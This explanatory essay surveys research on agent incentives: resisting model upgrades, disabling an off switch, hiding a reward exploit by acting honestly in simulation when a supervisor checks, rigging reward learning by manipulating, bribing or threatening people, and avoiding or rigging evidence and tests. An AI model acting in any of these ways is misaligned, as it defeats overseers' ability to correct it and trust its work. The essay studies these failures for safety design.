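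Suppose a cleaning robot's belief state is a pair of numbers, and its reward function treats the first as the probability that the floor is clean. The robot's current model lists that probability first. Its designers offer a new model that predicts the effects of vacuuming more accurately but lists the probability that the floor is dirty first. If the robot installs the new model and is later 90% sure that the floor is clean, its belief state is (0.1, 0.9) and its reward is 0.1. If it is 90% sure that the floor is dirty, its reward is 0.9. The upgraded robot would therefore prefer plans that leave the floor dirty.

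A change-considering robot can foresee this. Its current model predicts that the upgrade would lead to a dirty floor, and it judges that outcome by its current reward function, so it has a reason to refuse the upgrade even though the new model predicts better. It could also accept the new model and rewrite the reward function to read the second number instead of the first. Its later selves would then predict accurately and still aim for a clean floor. This change to the reward function is a sensible repair, but an outside observer might find it hard to distinguish from tampering.

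Besides the order of the numbers, a disagreement between the present model and its replacement could lead an agent to resist an upgrade. Suppose the robot's present model gives a high probability that the floor is dirty and predicts that the new model will classify it as clean. The robot then expects its later self to stop vacuuming too soon. If the present model is wrong, the robot will resist a correction it needs. An agent that trusts its model can welcome new evidence because it interprets the evidence with that model, but it has no such reason to welcome a new model.

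The path has the same shape as before:

first action → world model at time 2 → second action → state at time 3 → reward at time 3

Claims 8 and 9 in the 2021 version concern these agents. Belief-based reward removes the reason to falsify observations, but the agent may still have a reason to influence its world model if its planning is change-considering. A change-ignoring agent has no such reason.

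The August 2019 version concluded that none of its agents had an incentive to tamper with their beliefs, because an agent chooses actions using its present beliefs and can alter only its later ones. This argument still rules out tampering to make those later beliefs more optimistic, but it does not rule out tampering with them to influence how the agent will act.

The two versions differ in what the agent's first action can change. In the 2019 diagram, it could change only the agent's memory, so the second action still served the same goal. In the 2021 analysis, it can also change the world model. Because the reward function takes its input from that model, the second action may in effect serve a different goal, so the agent choosing the first action has a reason to control the second. The denial that agents have such a reason covered every agent in 2019, but now covers only those that ignore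 such changes.

Everitt and Hutter could already have made this correction in 2019. They wrote then that an agent could be change-considering or change-ignoring about its beliefs as well as its reward function, and they treated change-considering as the default because it matches reality. So the 2019 claim fails for the kind of agent they treated as the default.

### What the two agents do in the grid

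Because the parameters in the rocks-and-diamonds grid start out wrong, the two current-reward-function agents both begin by looking for rocks.

Suppose the shortest route to a rock crosses the user's tile, where the parameters return to their intended values. The change-considering agent predicts that if it crosses the tile, it will then bring in diamonds and keep rocks out, which is a bad result by its current parameters. If the detour is short enough, it walks around the user and keeps collecting rocks. It avoids the parameter tiles for the same reason, so unlike a standard reward maximiser, it does not tamper with the parameters. But it also avoids the user, which the designers did not want.

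The change-ignoring agent takes the shortest route because it expects to go on collecting rocks whichever tiles it crosses. When it reaches the user's tile, it gets the right parameters and starts collecting diamonds, as its designers intended. But it would cross a parameter tile just as readily. If the diamond tile lies on its way to the next diamond, the diamond parameter flips back to −1 and the agent stops collecting diamonds. It neither seeks correction nor avoids corruption, so whether it does the intended task depends on where the tiles are.

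If the parameters had been right from the start, the change-considering agent would have been the better choice, because it would have done the intended task and kept off the parameter tiles. Its resistance to change is useful if its present goal is right but harmful if it is wrong, and the agent cannot tell whether the goal is right by consulting the goal itself.

### Protecting a goal and accepting correction

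Designers want an agent to protect its goal from accidents and hostile outsiders but let the right people change it. Everitt and Hutter observe that an agent can generally do both only if it can recognise which changes come from its user. They divide the acceptance of correction into three parts. Tolerance means the agent has no incentive to prevent the user from changing its goal. Maintenance means it has an incentive to keep such changes possible, for example by repairing a broken communication channel. Temperance means it has an incentive to avoid hard-to-reverse changes to the world that the user might later object to.

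A change-ignoring agent has tolerance but often lacks the other two, while a change-considering agent may lack even tolerance. Everitt and Hutter imagine a change-ignoring agent that can start a diamond-making process nobody can stop. Its reward function counts diamonds without limit. The agent may understand its user well enough to predict that after a million diamonds the user will want no more and will change the reward function. It starts the process anyway, because its current reward function favors more diamonds. The agent doesn't resist when the user changes its goal, but the process continues to make diamonds.

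The change-ignoring agent also plans for a future that may not occur, so it can waste effort on a plan of several steps if its goal changes before it has finished. For example, it may push a rock halfway down a corridor, then meet the user, change its goal, and leave the rock blocking the way. The man who leaves his house savings in his current account makes the same mistake.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues point out that an agent could have a world model that correctly predicts the agent's own modification and still choose actions by the ignorant formula, which does not use that prediction. The designers must then ensure that the planner keeps using that formula. Everitt and Hutter warn that an agent may learn a change-considering world model by accident, because such a model is the accurate one.

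Everitt and Hutter offer some partial remedies. Designers can add a penalty for stepping on the parameter tiles, so that a change-ignoring agent avoids them as it would any other penalised tile. In the real world, designers would have to describe every harmful change well enough to penalise it, and Everitt and Hutter leave open whether that is feasible. Designers can also make an agent change-considering about some of its parts and change-ignoring about others. A robot could then let people edit its reward function and still protect its camera from damage. Two further designs in the 2021 version, direct learning and counterfactual reward functions, are meant to avoid the choice between change-considering and change-ignoring agents by giving the agent a goal that its actions do not alter.

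### Which learning algorithms behave like which agent

Many reinforcement-learning agents don't plan with an explicit model, so nobody explicitly decides whether they will consider changes to themselves. The choice of learning algorithm can still determine whether they do. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, study agents whose executed actions may differ from the ones their policy chose, because a supervisor overrides those choices or because the agent has damaged itself. In these cases, as when its goal changes, the agent will later act differently from how it would now choose to act. It can learn to take this into account or learn as if it would never happen.

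They compare four algorithms. Three of them keep a table of values Q(s, a), each an estimate of the total discounted reward that follows from taking action a in state s. After each step the agent receives a reward r and reaches a new state s′, and it moves the old estimate towards a target:

Q-learning: r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

Virtual Sarsa: r + γ · Q(s′, a′), where the agent draws a′ from its own policy

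Empirical Sarsa: r + γ · Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action that the agent actually executes next

Q-learning estimates future reward as if the agent will be free to take the best action at the next step, and Virtual Sarsa does so as if the agent will follow its own policy. Neither estimate includes overrides, so both algorithms learn the policy that would be best if nobody ever intervened, and in this respect they resemble a change-ignoring agent. Empirical Sarsa uses the action that occurred, so its estimates include the effect of later overrides, but it still ignores a possible override at the present step. The fourth algorithm, an evolution strategy, tries out whole policies and keeps those that earn more reward, so it accounts for every effect that overrides have on reward.

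Whether an algorithm ignores overrides depends on which next action it assumes. Everitt and Hutter had suggested in 2019 that it might depend on whether the algorithm is on-policy, meaning it learns the value of the policy it is following, or off-policy, meaning it learns the value of a different one, as Q-learning does. Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample, because it is on-policy and still ignores overrides. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa converge to the policies just described if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. For Empirical Sarsa they need a further condition, because in some environments its equations have no solution.

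They tested the algorithms on small grids. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent from moving unless it first disables its off switch. In another, the agent can drink whisky on the way to its goal, which earns a small reward but makes many of its later moves random. These are the learned policies after 100 million training steps:

| Algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
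| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No |

Each algorithm got exactly one of the two tasks right. Those that accepted interruption failed to protect themselves from the whisky, and those that avoided the whisky also stopped the supervisor from interrupting them. In some runs, Virtual Sarsa switched back and forth between behaviors on the off-switch task late in training, which the paper attributes to instability from a fixed learning rate. The experiments show the same trade-off that Everitt and Hutter found in theory, but they alter actions rather than reward functions or world models, so they support the analysis of goal changes only by analogy.

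A third environment shows what an algorithm that accounts for everything may do. The agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, and in either place it can complete the task honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Honest work earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. Before the agent does the real task, a supervisor runs its policy in simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent receives −3. To guarantee exploration, the environment sends the agent to the place it did not choose 10% of the time.

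Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa chose reality and tried to exploit the flaw everywhere, so the supervisor kept catching them. Their average reward was 0.9 × (−3) + 0.1 × 1 = −2.6. Empirical Sarsa took the abort into account and chose the simulation, where nobody was checking, for an average of 0.6. The evolution strategy found the policy with the highest reward, which was to work honestly in simulation and exploit the flaw in reality, for an average of 2.7. Working honestly in reality would have averaged 1.8. Each algorithm gave the same result in all 100 of its training runs.

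Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa are the preferable agents here, although they receive the least reward, because their failures make the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor. The evolution strategy's policy hides the flaw. That policy gets past the supervisor by having the right structure, without changing anything in the environment to weaken the oversight. Langlois and Everitt distinguish this from steering the world towards states with less oversight, such as one where the off switch no longer works.

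Designers have some control over which changes an agent ignores. The learner could record the move the agent intended instead of the drunken move it made, which would treat the whisky's effects as part of the environment. A Q-learning agent would then learn to avoid the whisky but still ignore the off switch. This works only if an override depends on just the current state and the action the policy chooses there, so it does not work in the simulation task, where the supervisor inspects the whole policy.

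## The view that a utility function still being learned can be steered

An agent that judges every plan by its present utility function has a reason to resist changes to that function. But designers who cannot write down exactly what they want may intend the agent to learn it from people, which requires the function to change. They could instead have the agent judge plans by the utility function it will have after learning more. This removes its reason to resist, but *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) shows that such an agent can score higher by influencing what it learns. The daughter who manages her father's savings is in this position, because she will be judged by the wishes he ends up stating and does better if they are modest.

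### Dewey's value learner

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed an agent that starts with many candidate utility functions and uses its history of actions and observations to decide how likely each one is. It values an action as follows:

value of action a = sum over h of P(h | history so far, a) · [sum over U of P(U | h) · U(h)]

Here h is a complete history up to some final step, U is a candidate utility function, and P(U | h) is the probability the agent would assign to U after that history. The agent therefore scores each possible future with the mixture of utility functions it would hold in that future.

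The online essay *value learners and wireheading* shows why the later mixture matters. A drone has to deliver a sandwich to a customer who may be at home or at work, and it can find out which before it delivers. Suppose the two places are equally likely, a correct delivery is worth 1, and finding out reduces the total by 0.1. If the drone judges by its present mixture, a delivery to either place is worth 0.5 and finding out first is worth only 0.4, so it guesses. Under Dewey's formula, finding out first is worth 0.9, because the drone will then hold the right utility function and deliver to the right place.

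But h contains the drone's own actions as well as the customer's replies, and the formula assigns more value to histories that end in a utility function that is easy to satisfy, regardless of how they got there. Suppose the office is so far away that a correct delivery there is worth only 0.5, and the drone treats the customer's text message as final. The drone then gains by asking a leading question that makes the customer more likely to reply "home".

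According to the essay, Dewey noted that the agent cannot deliberately raise the probability of one candidate utility function as long as the probabilities are well-behaved. The essay's own test for a design is to imagine a magic button that rewrites people's brains. The design is faulty if the agent would expect to gain by pressing the button.

### Cake or death

*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) shows how such probabilities can go wrong, using an example from an Eddie Izzard comedy sketch. An agent is unsure whether it should bake cakes or cause deaths, and gives each a probability of 0.5. It can make one cake or three deaths, and each item is worth 1 if it is the right kind. Before acting, the agent may ask its programmer which is right. Asking carries no penalty, and the answer removes the agent's uncertainty.

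An agent that doesn't ask will cause three deaths, which its undecided values score at 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. The value of asking depends on how the agent judges what it will do afterwards:

| How the agent judges its later actions | Ask | Don't ask |
|---|---|---|
| By its present values | 1 | 1.5 |
| By its later values, with the answer unknown | 2 | 1.5 |
| By its later values, when it can predict the answer "cake" | 1 | 1.5 |

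In the first case, the agent expects to make one cake or three deaths with equal probability and currently gives every item half value, so the expected value is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1. It stays undecided because its later self would act on values it does not yet hold. The second case corrects this by having the agent count whatever it will make at full value. *Cake, or death!*, an earlier online post on the problem, calculates that asking is then worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.

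The third agent has worked out what the programmer will say, but its learning rule changes its values only when it hears the answer, so it avoids asking and causes three deaths. If its options were three cakes or one death, it would be very keen to ask, and Armstrong warns that it would give up some utility to get "cake" confirmed.

He compares this with ordinary beliefs. Someone who expects a test to raise their confidence in a hypothesis should already be more confident. A good test may move a probability a long way, but the possible moves must average to zero. He likewise requires that no action change the *expected* probability that a given utility function is correct, and calls this "conservation of expected ethics". When the agent doesn't know the answer, asking moves the probability of cake from 0.5 to either 0 or 1, with an average of 0.5. When the agent can predict the answer "cake",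 asking raises the probability to 1 and not asking leaves it at 0.5, which violates the condition.

### Learning a career from two parents

In 2020, Armstrong and colleagues turned these ideas into general definitions. A reward function R assigns a number to a complete history. A reward-learning process, ρ, assigns to each complete history h a probability for each reward function:

h → P(R | h, ρ)

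The agent chooses the policy with the highest expected score. It scores each complete history using the reward functions that ρ would produce at the end of that history.

Their main example is a child who wants to know whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent and adopts whatever that parent says. The banker reward function is easier to satisfy and pays 10, while the doctor function pays 1. The consequences of this rule depend on what the child believes about the parents:

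| Beliefs about the answers | Value of asking the mother | Value of asking the father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 5.5 | 5.5 | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent's answer is an independent coin flip | 5.5 | 5.5 | Unriggable, but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 10 | 1 | Riggable |

If the parents agree on which career the child should pursue, asking either of them tells the child something about the world that was true before either parent spoke. But if the child knows that they disagree and asks the mother, who favors banking, the asking makes banking the right career, so the child is choosing a goal, although the rule for adopting it looks like learning.

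A capable agent that learns its utility function from people's answers could influence those answers. Armstrong lists several ways to do this, such as timing questions for when people are tired, using ambiguous wording, bribing or threatening people, or taking over the communication channel and answering itself. He also mentions the trolley problem, in which people judge pulling a lever differently from pushing a man, although either act kills one person to save several. An agent that has to generalise from examples could present whichever version gets the verdict it prefers. Armstrong and colleagues describe an algorithm that asks a user for a secret password and earns reward when the user enters it correctly, which gives the algorithm a reason to tell the user the password.

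### Unriggable and uninfluenceable

To state the definitions, let e(h) be the average reward function after history h, weighted by the probabilities that ρ assigns:

e(h) = sum over R of P(R | h, ρ) · R

A child who is equally unsure of both careers has an e(h) that is half the banker function and half the doctor function. A learning process is *unriggable* if, from every point the agent might reach,

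sum over h of P(h | history so far, π) · e(h)

is the same for every policy π. The agent may still learn a great deal, but it cannot shift the average conclusion by acting differently.

A process is *uninfluenceable* if its conclusions come entirely from beliefs about the environment. There must be a rule, η, that says how probable each reward function is in each possible environment μ, such that

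P(R | h, ρ) = sum over μ of P(R | η, μ) · P(μ | h).

In the parents example, an environment μ specifies what both parents would say. The agent's actions can affect which evidence it sees about μ, but not μ itself.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. A Bayesian agent's expected later belief about the environment equals its present belief, whatever evidence it chooses to collect. The rule η turns those beliefs into probabilities for reward functions, so the expected probabilities are also the same under every policy.

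The reverse does not hold, and the child who treats the two answers as independent coin flips is a counterexample. The expected conclusion is half banker and half doctor whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable. But it is influenceable, because no η works for the environment where the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor". If the child asks the mother and hears "banker", this environment is still possible and the child is certain that the banker function is correct, so η must give the banker function probability 1 there. If the child asks the father and hears "doctor", η must by the same reasoning give the doctor function probability 1 in the same environment.

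### Giving up reward by every standard

Now suppose that asking the mother carries a penalty of 1 under both reward functions, and that the child knows she will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor".

| Choice | Score by the banker function | Score by the doctor function | Function the child adopts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | Banker |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | Doctor |

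Asking the father is better by 1 under either function. The child asks the mother anyway, because it compares the 9 it will get as a banker with the 1 it will get as a doctor. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty, meaning that some other policy is guaranteed to do better according to every reward function the agent might learn.

This behaviour depends on the reward values. If both careers gave a reward of 10, the child would gain nothing by choosing between them and would avoid the penalty. The theorem therefore lets the reward functions vary. Under it, a process is riggable if and only if its reward functions can be relabelled so that the best policy sacrifices reward with certainty. Relabelling replaces the original reward functions with others, in a way that preserves weighted averages, and keeps the rule for learning them.

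One half of the proof builds such a relabelling. If a process is riggable, there is a point where two actions, a and b, lead to different expected reward functions. Take the latest such point, so that nothing the agent does afterwards can shift the expected conclusion. Then relabel the functions so that each of them pays exactly 1 less after a than after b, and 0 if the agent takes neither action. Choose the relabelling so that these are the two expected functions:

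| Expected function | Pays after a | Pays after b |
|---|---|---|
| The one the agent gets by taking a | 1 | 2 |
| The one the agent gets by taking b | −1 | 0 |

The agent expects a utility of 1 from a and 0 from b, so it takes a, even though b scores 1 higher than a under every utility function. The construction works only if the two expected functions differ, because a single function could not produce both rows of the table.

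The other half shows that an agent with an unriggable process never behaves like this. Suppose policy b is guaranteed to beat policy a under every candidate function. Then each function has a cut-off such that b always scores above it and a always scores below it. The average cut-off depends only on the expected reward function, which is the same for both policies because the process is unriggable. So b's value is above that average and a's is below it, and the agent chooses b.

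### Inverting the conclusion

An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent that is about to play chess. A coin flip decides which side it plays, and it is supposed to be rewarded if that side wins. Before the flip, the agent can swap the two reward functions, so that it will be rewarded if its opponent wins instead. The probability that it will be rewarded for a White win is 0.5 whether or not it makes the swap, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning. Against an equal opponent, and leaving draws aside, the agent's expected reward is about 0.5 without the swap and nearly 1 if it makes the swap and then loses deliberately.

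Armstrong had found a similar gap in his own condition in 2015. Suppose the cake-or-death agent can make three of one item or one of the other, but does not yet know which is easy. It will find out before it has to act, so it plans to make three of the easy item, for an expected score of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. A reliable source offers to tell it whether the easy item or the hard one is right, and the agent can predict that the answer will be "the hard one". It would then make one of the hard item, for a score of 1, so it avoids the source. Cake and death each keep an expected probability of 0.5 either way, so the agent has conserved expected ethics. But it has controlled the connection between the goal and how hard the goal is to achieve, just as the chess agent controls the connection between its goal and the side it plays.

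As a fix, Armstrong proposed requiring the expected probabilities to be independent of the agent's actions *given any fact*, such as "cake is easy". He was unsure how to build such an agent and thought the condition might be too strong to be useful.

Even an uninfluenceable process can produce the chess agent's behaviour. Armstrong and colleagues prove that for every unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one with the same expected conclusions, and therefore the same best policy, if the set of possible environments is large enough. For the child with two independent parents, their construction assigns these reward functions:

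- both parents would say "banker": 1.5 × banker − 0.5 × doctor
- both would say "doctor": 1.5 × doctor − 0.5 × banker
- they would disagree: 0.5 × banker + 0.5 × doctor

When the mother says "banker", the father is equally likely to agree or disagree. The average of the first and third functions is the banker function, so the child behaves as before. The child cannot change which of the three functions applies, but few people would choose these functions to describe a good career. The theorem also applies to the chess example, so some uninfluenceable process also leads the agent to swap its reward and lose on purpose. Making the goal a fixed fact about the environment stops the agent from changing it, but designers still have to pick the right fact.

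### Asking, asking selectively and not asking

An agent may ask people what they want because it needs to know, rather than to steer the answer. To compare the two cases, Armstrong and colleagues put the parents on a small grid. The agent starts one step from the father, two steps from the mother, and one step each from a pile of money, worth 10 to a banker, and a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1. An agent that has asked neither parent gives each career a probability of 0.5. The researchers ran Q-learning 1,000 times in each setting and treated the mother's answer as correct.

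| What the agent knows | What it learns to do | Score by its own count | Score by the mother's answer | Best available by the mother's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree | Asks the father, then does as he says | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| The answers are independent | Asks the father, then does as he says | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
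| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |

When the parents agree, the agent asks before it commits, which is what designers usually want, because asking is worth 5.2 and taking the money without asking is worth 4.9. When the parents' answers are independent, the agent asks the father only because he is closer, and its score, as measured by the mother's answer, falls by more than half.

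When the agent knows that the parents disagree, it goes to the mother, although the father is closer, because she will say "banker". It already knows her answer, but its learning rule doesn't take that knowledge into account. It therefore gives up 0.4 more reward than if it went straight to the money, which is a small case of sacrificing reward with certainty. When both parents would say "doctor", asking either would leave the agent with a goal worth at most 1, so it avoids them and keeps its half-belief in banking. An agent may also have reasons to avoid evidence about the state of the world, rather than about its goal, but that is a separate problem.

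These results check the theory in a setting where the researchers wrote the learning rule by hand and the agent had only 36 possible states. They do not show how often other systems would learn such a rule.

The cases suggest that learning can be distinguished from steering by testing whether the agent will give something up to get an answer it can already predict, or to avoid an answer. Armstrong says that an agent satisfying his full condition would want information about its values only to make better decisions. Designers might still want a young agent to be especially eager to ask, and could add a bonus for learning about its values. He points out that this would give the agent an incentive to steer what it learns. For example, it might avoid someone whose opinion would make it less sure of values it has already learned.

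Standard results on the value of information show that an agent with fixed values never expects to do worse by receiving free information before it acts. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) extends the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, a general theory of rational choice, to agents that refine their values, and proves a value-of-information theorem for such refinements. This gives formal support to the idea that learning about values can be worthwhile. No theorem of this kind can cover every way of changing values, because the agent that can predict "cake" expects to do worse by asking a free question.

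### Objections and changing preferences

One objection is that a rigging agent is behaving consistently. *Value learners and wireheading* points out that a rule for changing an agent's utility function according to its history is equivalent to a fixed utility function over histories. By that function, the child who asks the mother scores 9 instead of 1 and sacrifices nothing. Armstrong and colleagues accept the equivalence, but add that one can't tell from the combined function whether the process behind it is riggable, and it is the process they object to. If designers meant the child to discover which career is right, a rule that rewards the child for picking the more agreeable parent doesn't do what they intended.

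A stronger objection is that designers would have to build the agent oddly to get this problem. In the comments on *Cake, or death!*, a reader notes that the puzzle seems to disappear if a "possible world" specifies what would happen under each of the agent's strategies. The programmer's readiness to say "cake" is then already a fact about the world, and an agent that knows this fact will value cake without asking. Designers could similarly treat people's answers as evidence about preferences that were fixed before the agent acted. Suppose either banker or doctor is the right career for the child, both are equally likely beforehand, and each parent independently identifies the right one 80% of the time. A child who knows that the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor" then gives each career a probability of 0.5, whichever parent they ask.

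An agent built this way has no motive to steer the answers, but it can still draw false conclusions from them if its model of people is wrong. Armstrong and colleagues also doubt that designers can easily settle everything in advance. An uninfluenceable process that refers to "asking a parent" needs definitions of "asking" and "parent" that the agent can apply to the world. A learning process that people can revise while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable, since the agent can affect their revisions. Uninfluenceability therefore conflicts with the common wish to correct an agent after deployment, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest looking for compromises that are "almost unriggable" and easier to revise.

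Trying to discover a person's fixed preference also assumes that they have one. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) drops this assumption. It uses a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, a model of sequential choice with a family of reward functions rather than one. A person's reward function can change over time, and the AI system's actions can influence how it changes. If the father really does lose his wish to travel after a year of his daughter's questions, her record of his wishes is accurate, but she has still influenced them. Whether she has served him well depends on whether his earlier wishes, his later ones or some combination should count. The paper compares eight ways of answering such questions and finds that each may either permit undesirable influence or make the system too cautious to be practical.

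## Whether rewarding beliefs leads an agent to avoid evidence

An agent can leave its world model and its goal alone and still control what evidence reaches the model. A man who does not open his credit-card bill does this because he would rather stay unsure of what he owes than find out. Whether an artificial agent would have a similar reason to avoid evidence depends on whether its designers score the state of the world it now predicts or the belief about that state it predicts it will hold later.

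### Scoring a predicted state or a predicted belief

Everitt and Hutter scored states in the 2019 version of their paper and beliefs in the 2021 version. The 2019 algorithm simulates the hidden states that each policy would lead to, along with the observations, and adds up

sum over k of R(S_k),

where S_k is the simulated state at time k. The simulated observations matter only because the policy reacts to them. If the floor stays dirty in a simulated future and the robot never looks at it, that future scores 0.

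In the 2021 algorithm, the agent adds up

sum over k of R(B_k),

where B_k is the belief state that its present world model would produce at time k from the simulated actions and observations. If the robot never looks at the dirty floor, its belief state may still give a clean floor a probability of 0.6. That future therefore scores R(0.6), which could be more than 0.

The earlier algorithm needs a world model with explicit rules for how hidden states change and how they produce observations. In the 2021 design, the model only has to predict observations. Its belief state can be the internal state of a neural network, which may contain no list of states that a reward function could use as input.

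But the 2021 agent also resembles one that, according to Everitt and Hutter in 2019, *would* tamper with its beliefs because it scored its own predicted mental states. The 2021 agent has some protection because its present model computes B_k, so corrupting a later model does not change that calculation. This is part of why a change-ignoring agent has no reason to influence its model (Claim 9). However, the calculation uses later observations as inputs, and the agent's actions affect those observations.

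An appendix to the 2021 version lists what each variable depends on, and these dependencies form a path:

first action → how the sensors relate to the world at time 2 → observation at time 2 → belief state at time 2 → reward at time 2

This path includes none of the agent's later actions, so the rule for information links does not apply. Controlling the observations may therefore be an instrumental goal under the main rule for causal diagrams. The smaller diagrams behind Claims 8 and 9 do not show this path because they leave out the observations. The agent's need for informative observations weakens this incentive, as it does in the grid with fake diamonds.

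Everitt and Hutter say that belief-based reward solves the problem of falsified observations only if the reward function can determine from the belief state whether the task is complete. If the function misclassifies some belief states, the agent may try to enter them. The observations must also reveal progress at least some of the time, because a belief state holds no more information than the history it summarises. Everitt and Hutter suggest that designers can encourage the agent to produce revealing observations by rewarding it only when the task is clearly complete. Whether this works depends on how the reward varies with the agent's confidence.

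### Why later beliefs average out to the present one

Suppose an agent is about to run a test whose possible results are o. If it updates by Bayes' rule, its later probability that the floor is clean will be P(clean | o). The average of these later probabilities is

sum over o of P(o) · P(clean | o) = sum over o of P(clean and o) = P(clean),

which is its present probability. This holds for any test that does not affect the floor.

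If the reward is linear in the probability p, meaning that its graph is a straight line, the expected reward also stays the same. The agent then has no reason to seek or avoid evidence for its own sake. If the graph curves downwards (a concave reward), the reward for an average belief is higher than the average reward for the separate beliefs, so the agent does better by staying unsure. If the graph curves upwards (a convex reward), the agent does better by finding out. For an agent whose present belief is 0.6 and which cannot act on the result, a perfect test has these effects:

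| Reward for belief p | Without the test | With the test |
|---|---|---|
| p (linear) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Square root of p (concave) | 0.77 | 0.6 |
| p squared (convex) | 0.36 | 0.6 |
| 1 if p is at least 0.5, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 1 if p is at least 0.9, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.6 |

The second column of numbers is the same throughout because every reward in the table is 1 when the agent is certain that the floor is clean and 0 when it is certain that the floor is dirty. With a threshold reward, an agent that has already passed the threshold can only lose reward by testing, while an agent below it can only gain.

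Hibbard's 2012 utility function falls under the linear case, because it is an average over the possible hidden histories. With a fixed model, it therefore makes no difference to his agent whether a plan is scored with present probabilities or with the ones it will have after more observations. Designers who use belief-based reward can get the same result if the belief state is a list of probabilities. They can write a reward function for states and take its average:

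R(B) = sum over s of B(s) · R(s)

This gives a plan the same expected score as the 2019 algorithm does, provided one model produces both the predictions and the beliefs. If two components of the agent assign different probabilities, even a linear reward can give it a reason to avoid evidence. Suppose the planner assigns a probability of 0.6 to the floor being clean, but the reward equals the belief of a second component, which is 0.8. By the planner's estimate, a perfect test would move the second component's belief to 1 with probability 0.6 and to 0 with probability 0.4, for an expected reward of 0.6. The reward without the test is 0.8, so the planner avoids the test. If the second component's belief had started at 0.3, the planner would have chosen the test.

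Economists study a similar situation in which one person chooses the evidence and another forms the belief. *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, by Alonso and Câmara, gives the example of a politician who designs a policy experiment to make a bureaucrat work harder. The bureaucrat's effort is a concave function of how valuable he expects the policy to be. If the two share prior beliefs, no experiment raises his effort on average, so the politician does not benefit from running one. An agent whose reward is a concave function of its own later beliefs is in the politician's position.

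### An agent that earns its reward by staying unsure

In an example with illustrative numbers, a robot believes with probability 0.6 that it has done its task. It can run a test that is always right without losing reward. It can also repair its work for a penalty of 0.1, after which the task is certainly done. One version of the robot gets a reward of 1 if the task is in fact done, and the other gets a reward of 1 if its belief that the task is done is at least 0.5.

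| Plan | Reward for the true state | Reward for a belief of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.6 | 1 |
| Repair without testing | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Test, and repair if needed | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The last row is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.9, because the robot gives up reward for a repair only when the test shows it needs one. The robot rewarded for the true state runs the test. The other robot does nothing and leaves the task undone 40% of the time. It estimates this probability correctly, and its model and reward function are intact.

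This robot would gain nothing by taping a photograph of a clean floor over its camera, because it would know that the photograph was there. It does have a reason to close the shutter, since that keeps its belief at 0.6, which is all it needs. Defining utility over the model has removed the reason to fake evidence but not the reason to block it. Hibbard argued that an agent must keep observing to sharpen its probabilities, but this robot gets no extra utility from sharper probabilities.

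A robot that cannot avoid a test may still prefer to have it earlier or later. Suppose an inspector will reveal the true state at some point during ten steps, the robot earns its reward at every step, and no repair is possible. With a threshold of 0.5, inspection at the first step gives an expected total reward of 10 × 0.6 = 6, while inspection at the last step gives 9 + 0.6 = 9.6, so the robot tries to delay the inspector. With a threshold of 0.9, early inspection still gives 6 but late inspection gives only 0.6, so the robot prefers to be inspected immediately. A linear reward gives 6 in both cases.

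### Tests designed to flatter

With a threshold of 0.9 and no repair, the robot has a reason to test, but a perfect test is not the best one for it. The perfect test brings its belief above the threshold with probability 0.6. Suppose it can instead design a test that always passes finished work and also passes unfinished work one time in six. The probability of a pass is then

0.6 + 0.4 × 1/6 = 2/3,

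and after a pass the robot's belief that the task is done is 0.6 / (2/3) = 0.9, just enough for the reward. A failed test proves that the task is not done. The robot knows exactly how lenient the test is and takes this into account, yet it still prefers the lenient test.

The agent's probability of success is at most 0.6 / 0.9, or two thirds, because its later beliefs must average 0.6 and every success needs a belief of at least 0.9. In general, an agent with belief p can reach a higher threshold c with a probability of at most p / c.

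Kamenica and Gentzkow study the same problem in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), using the example of a prosecutor and a judge. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, while the prosecutor wants a conviction either way. Both initially believe the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3, and the judge convicts if her probability of guilt reaches 0.5. She acquits if she gets no evidence, and convicts 30% of the time if the investigation is perfect. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. The judge then convicts 60% of the time (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6), even though she knows how the investigation works and reasons correctly.

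Kamenica and Gentzkow explain that Bayes' rule fixes only the average of the judge's later beliefs. The prosecutor may therefore benefit whenever the judge's action is not linear in her beliefs. In an agent with belief-based reward, the planner is like the prosecutor and the world model like the judge. A planner that cannot corrupt the world model may still gain by choosing what evidence it receives.

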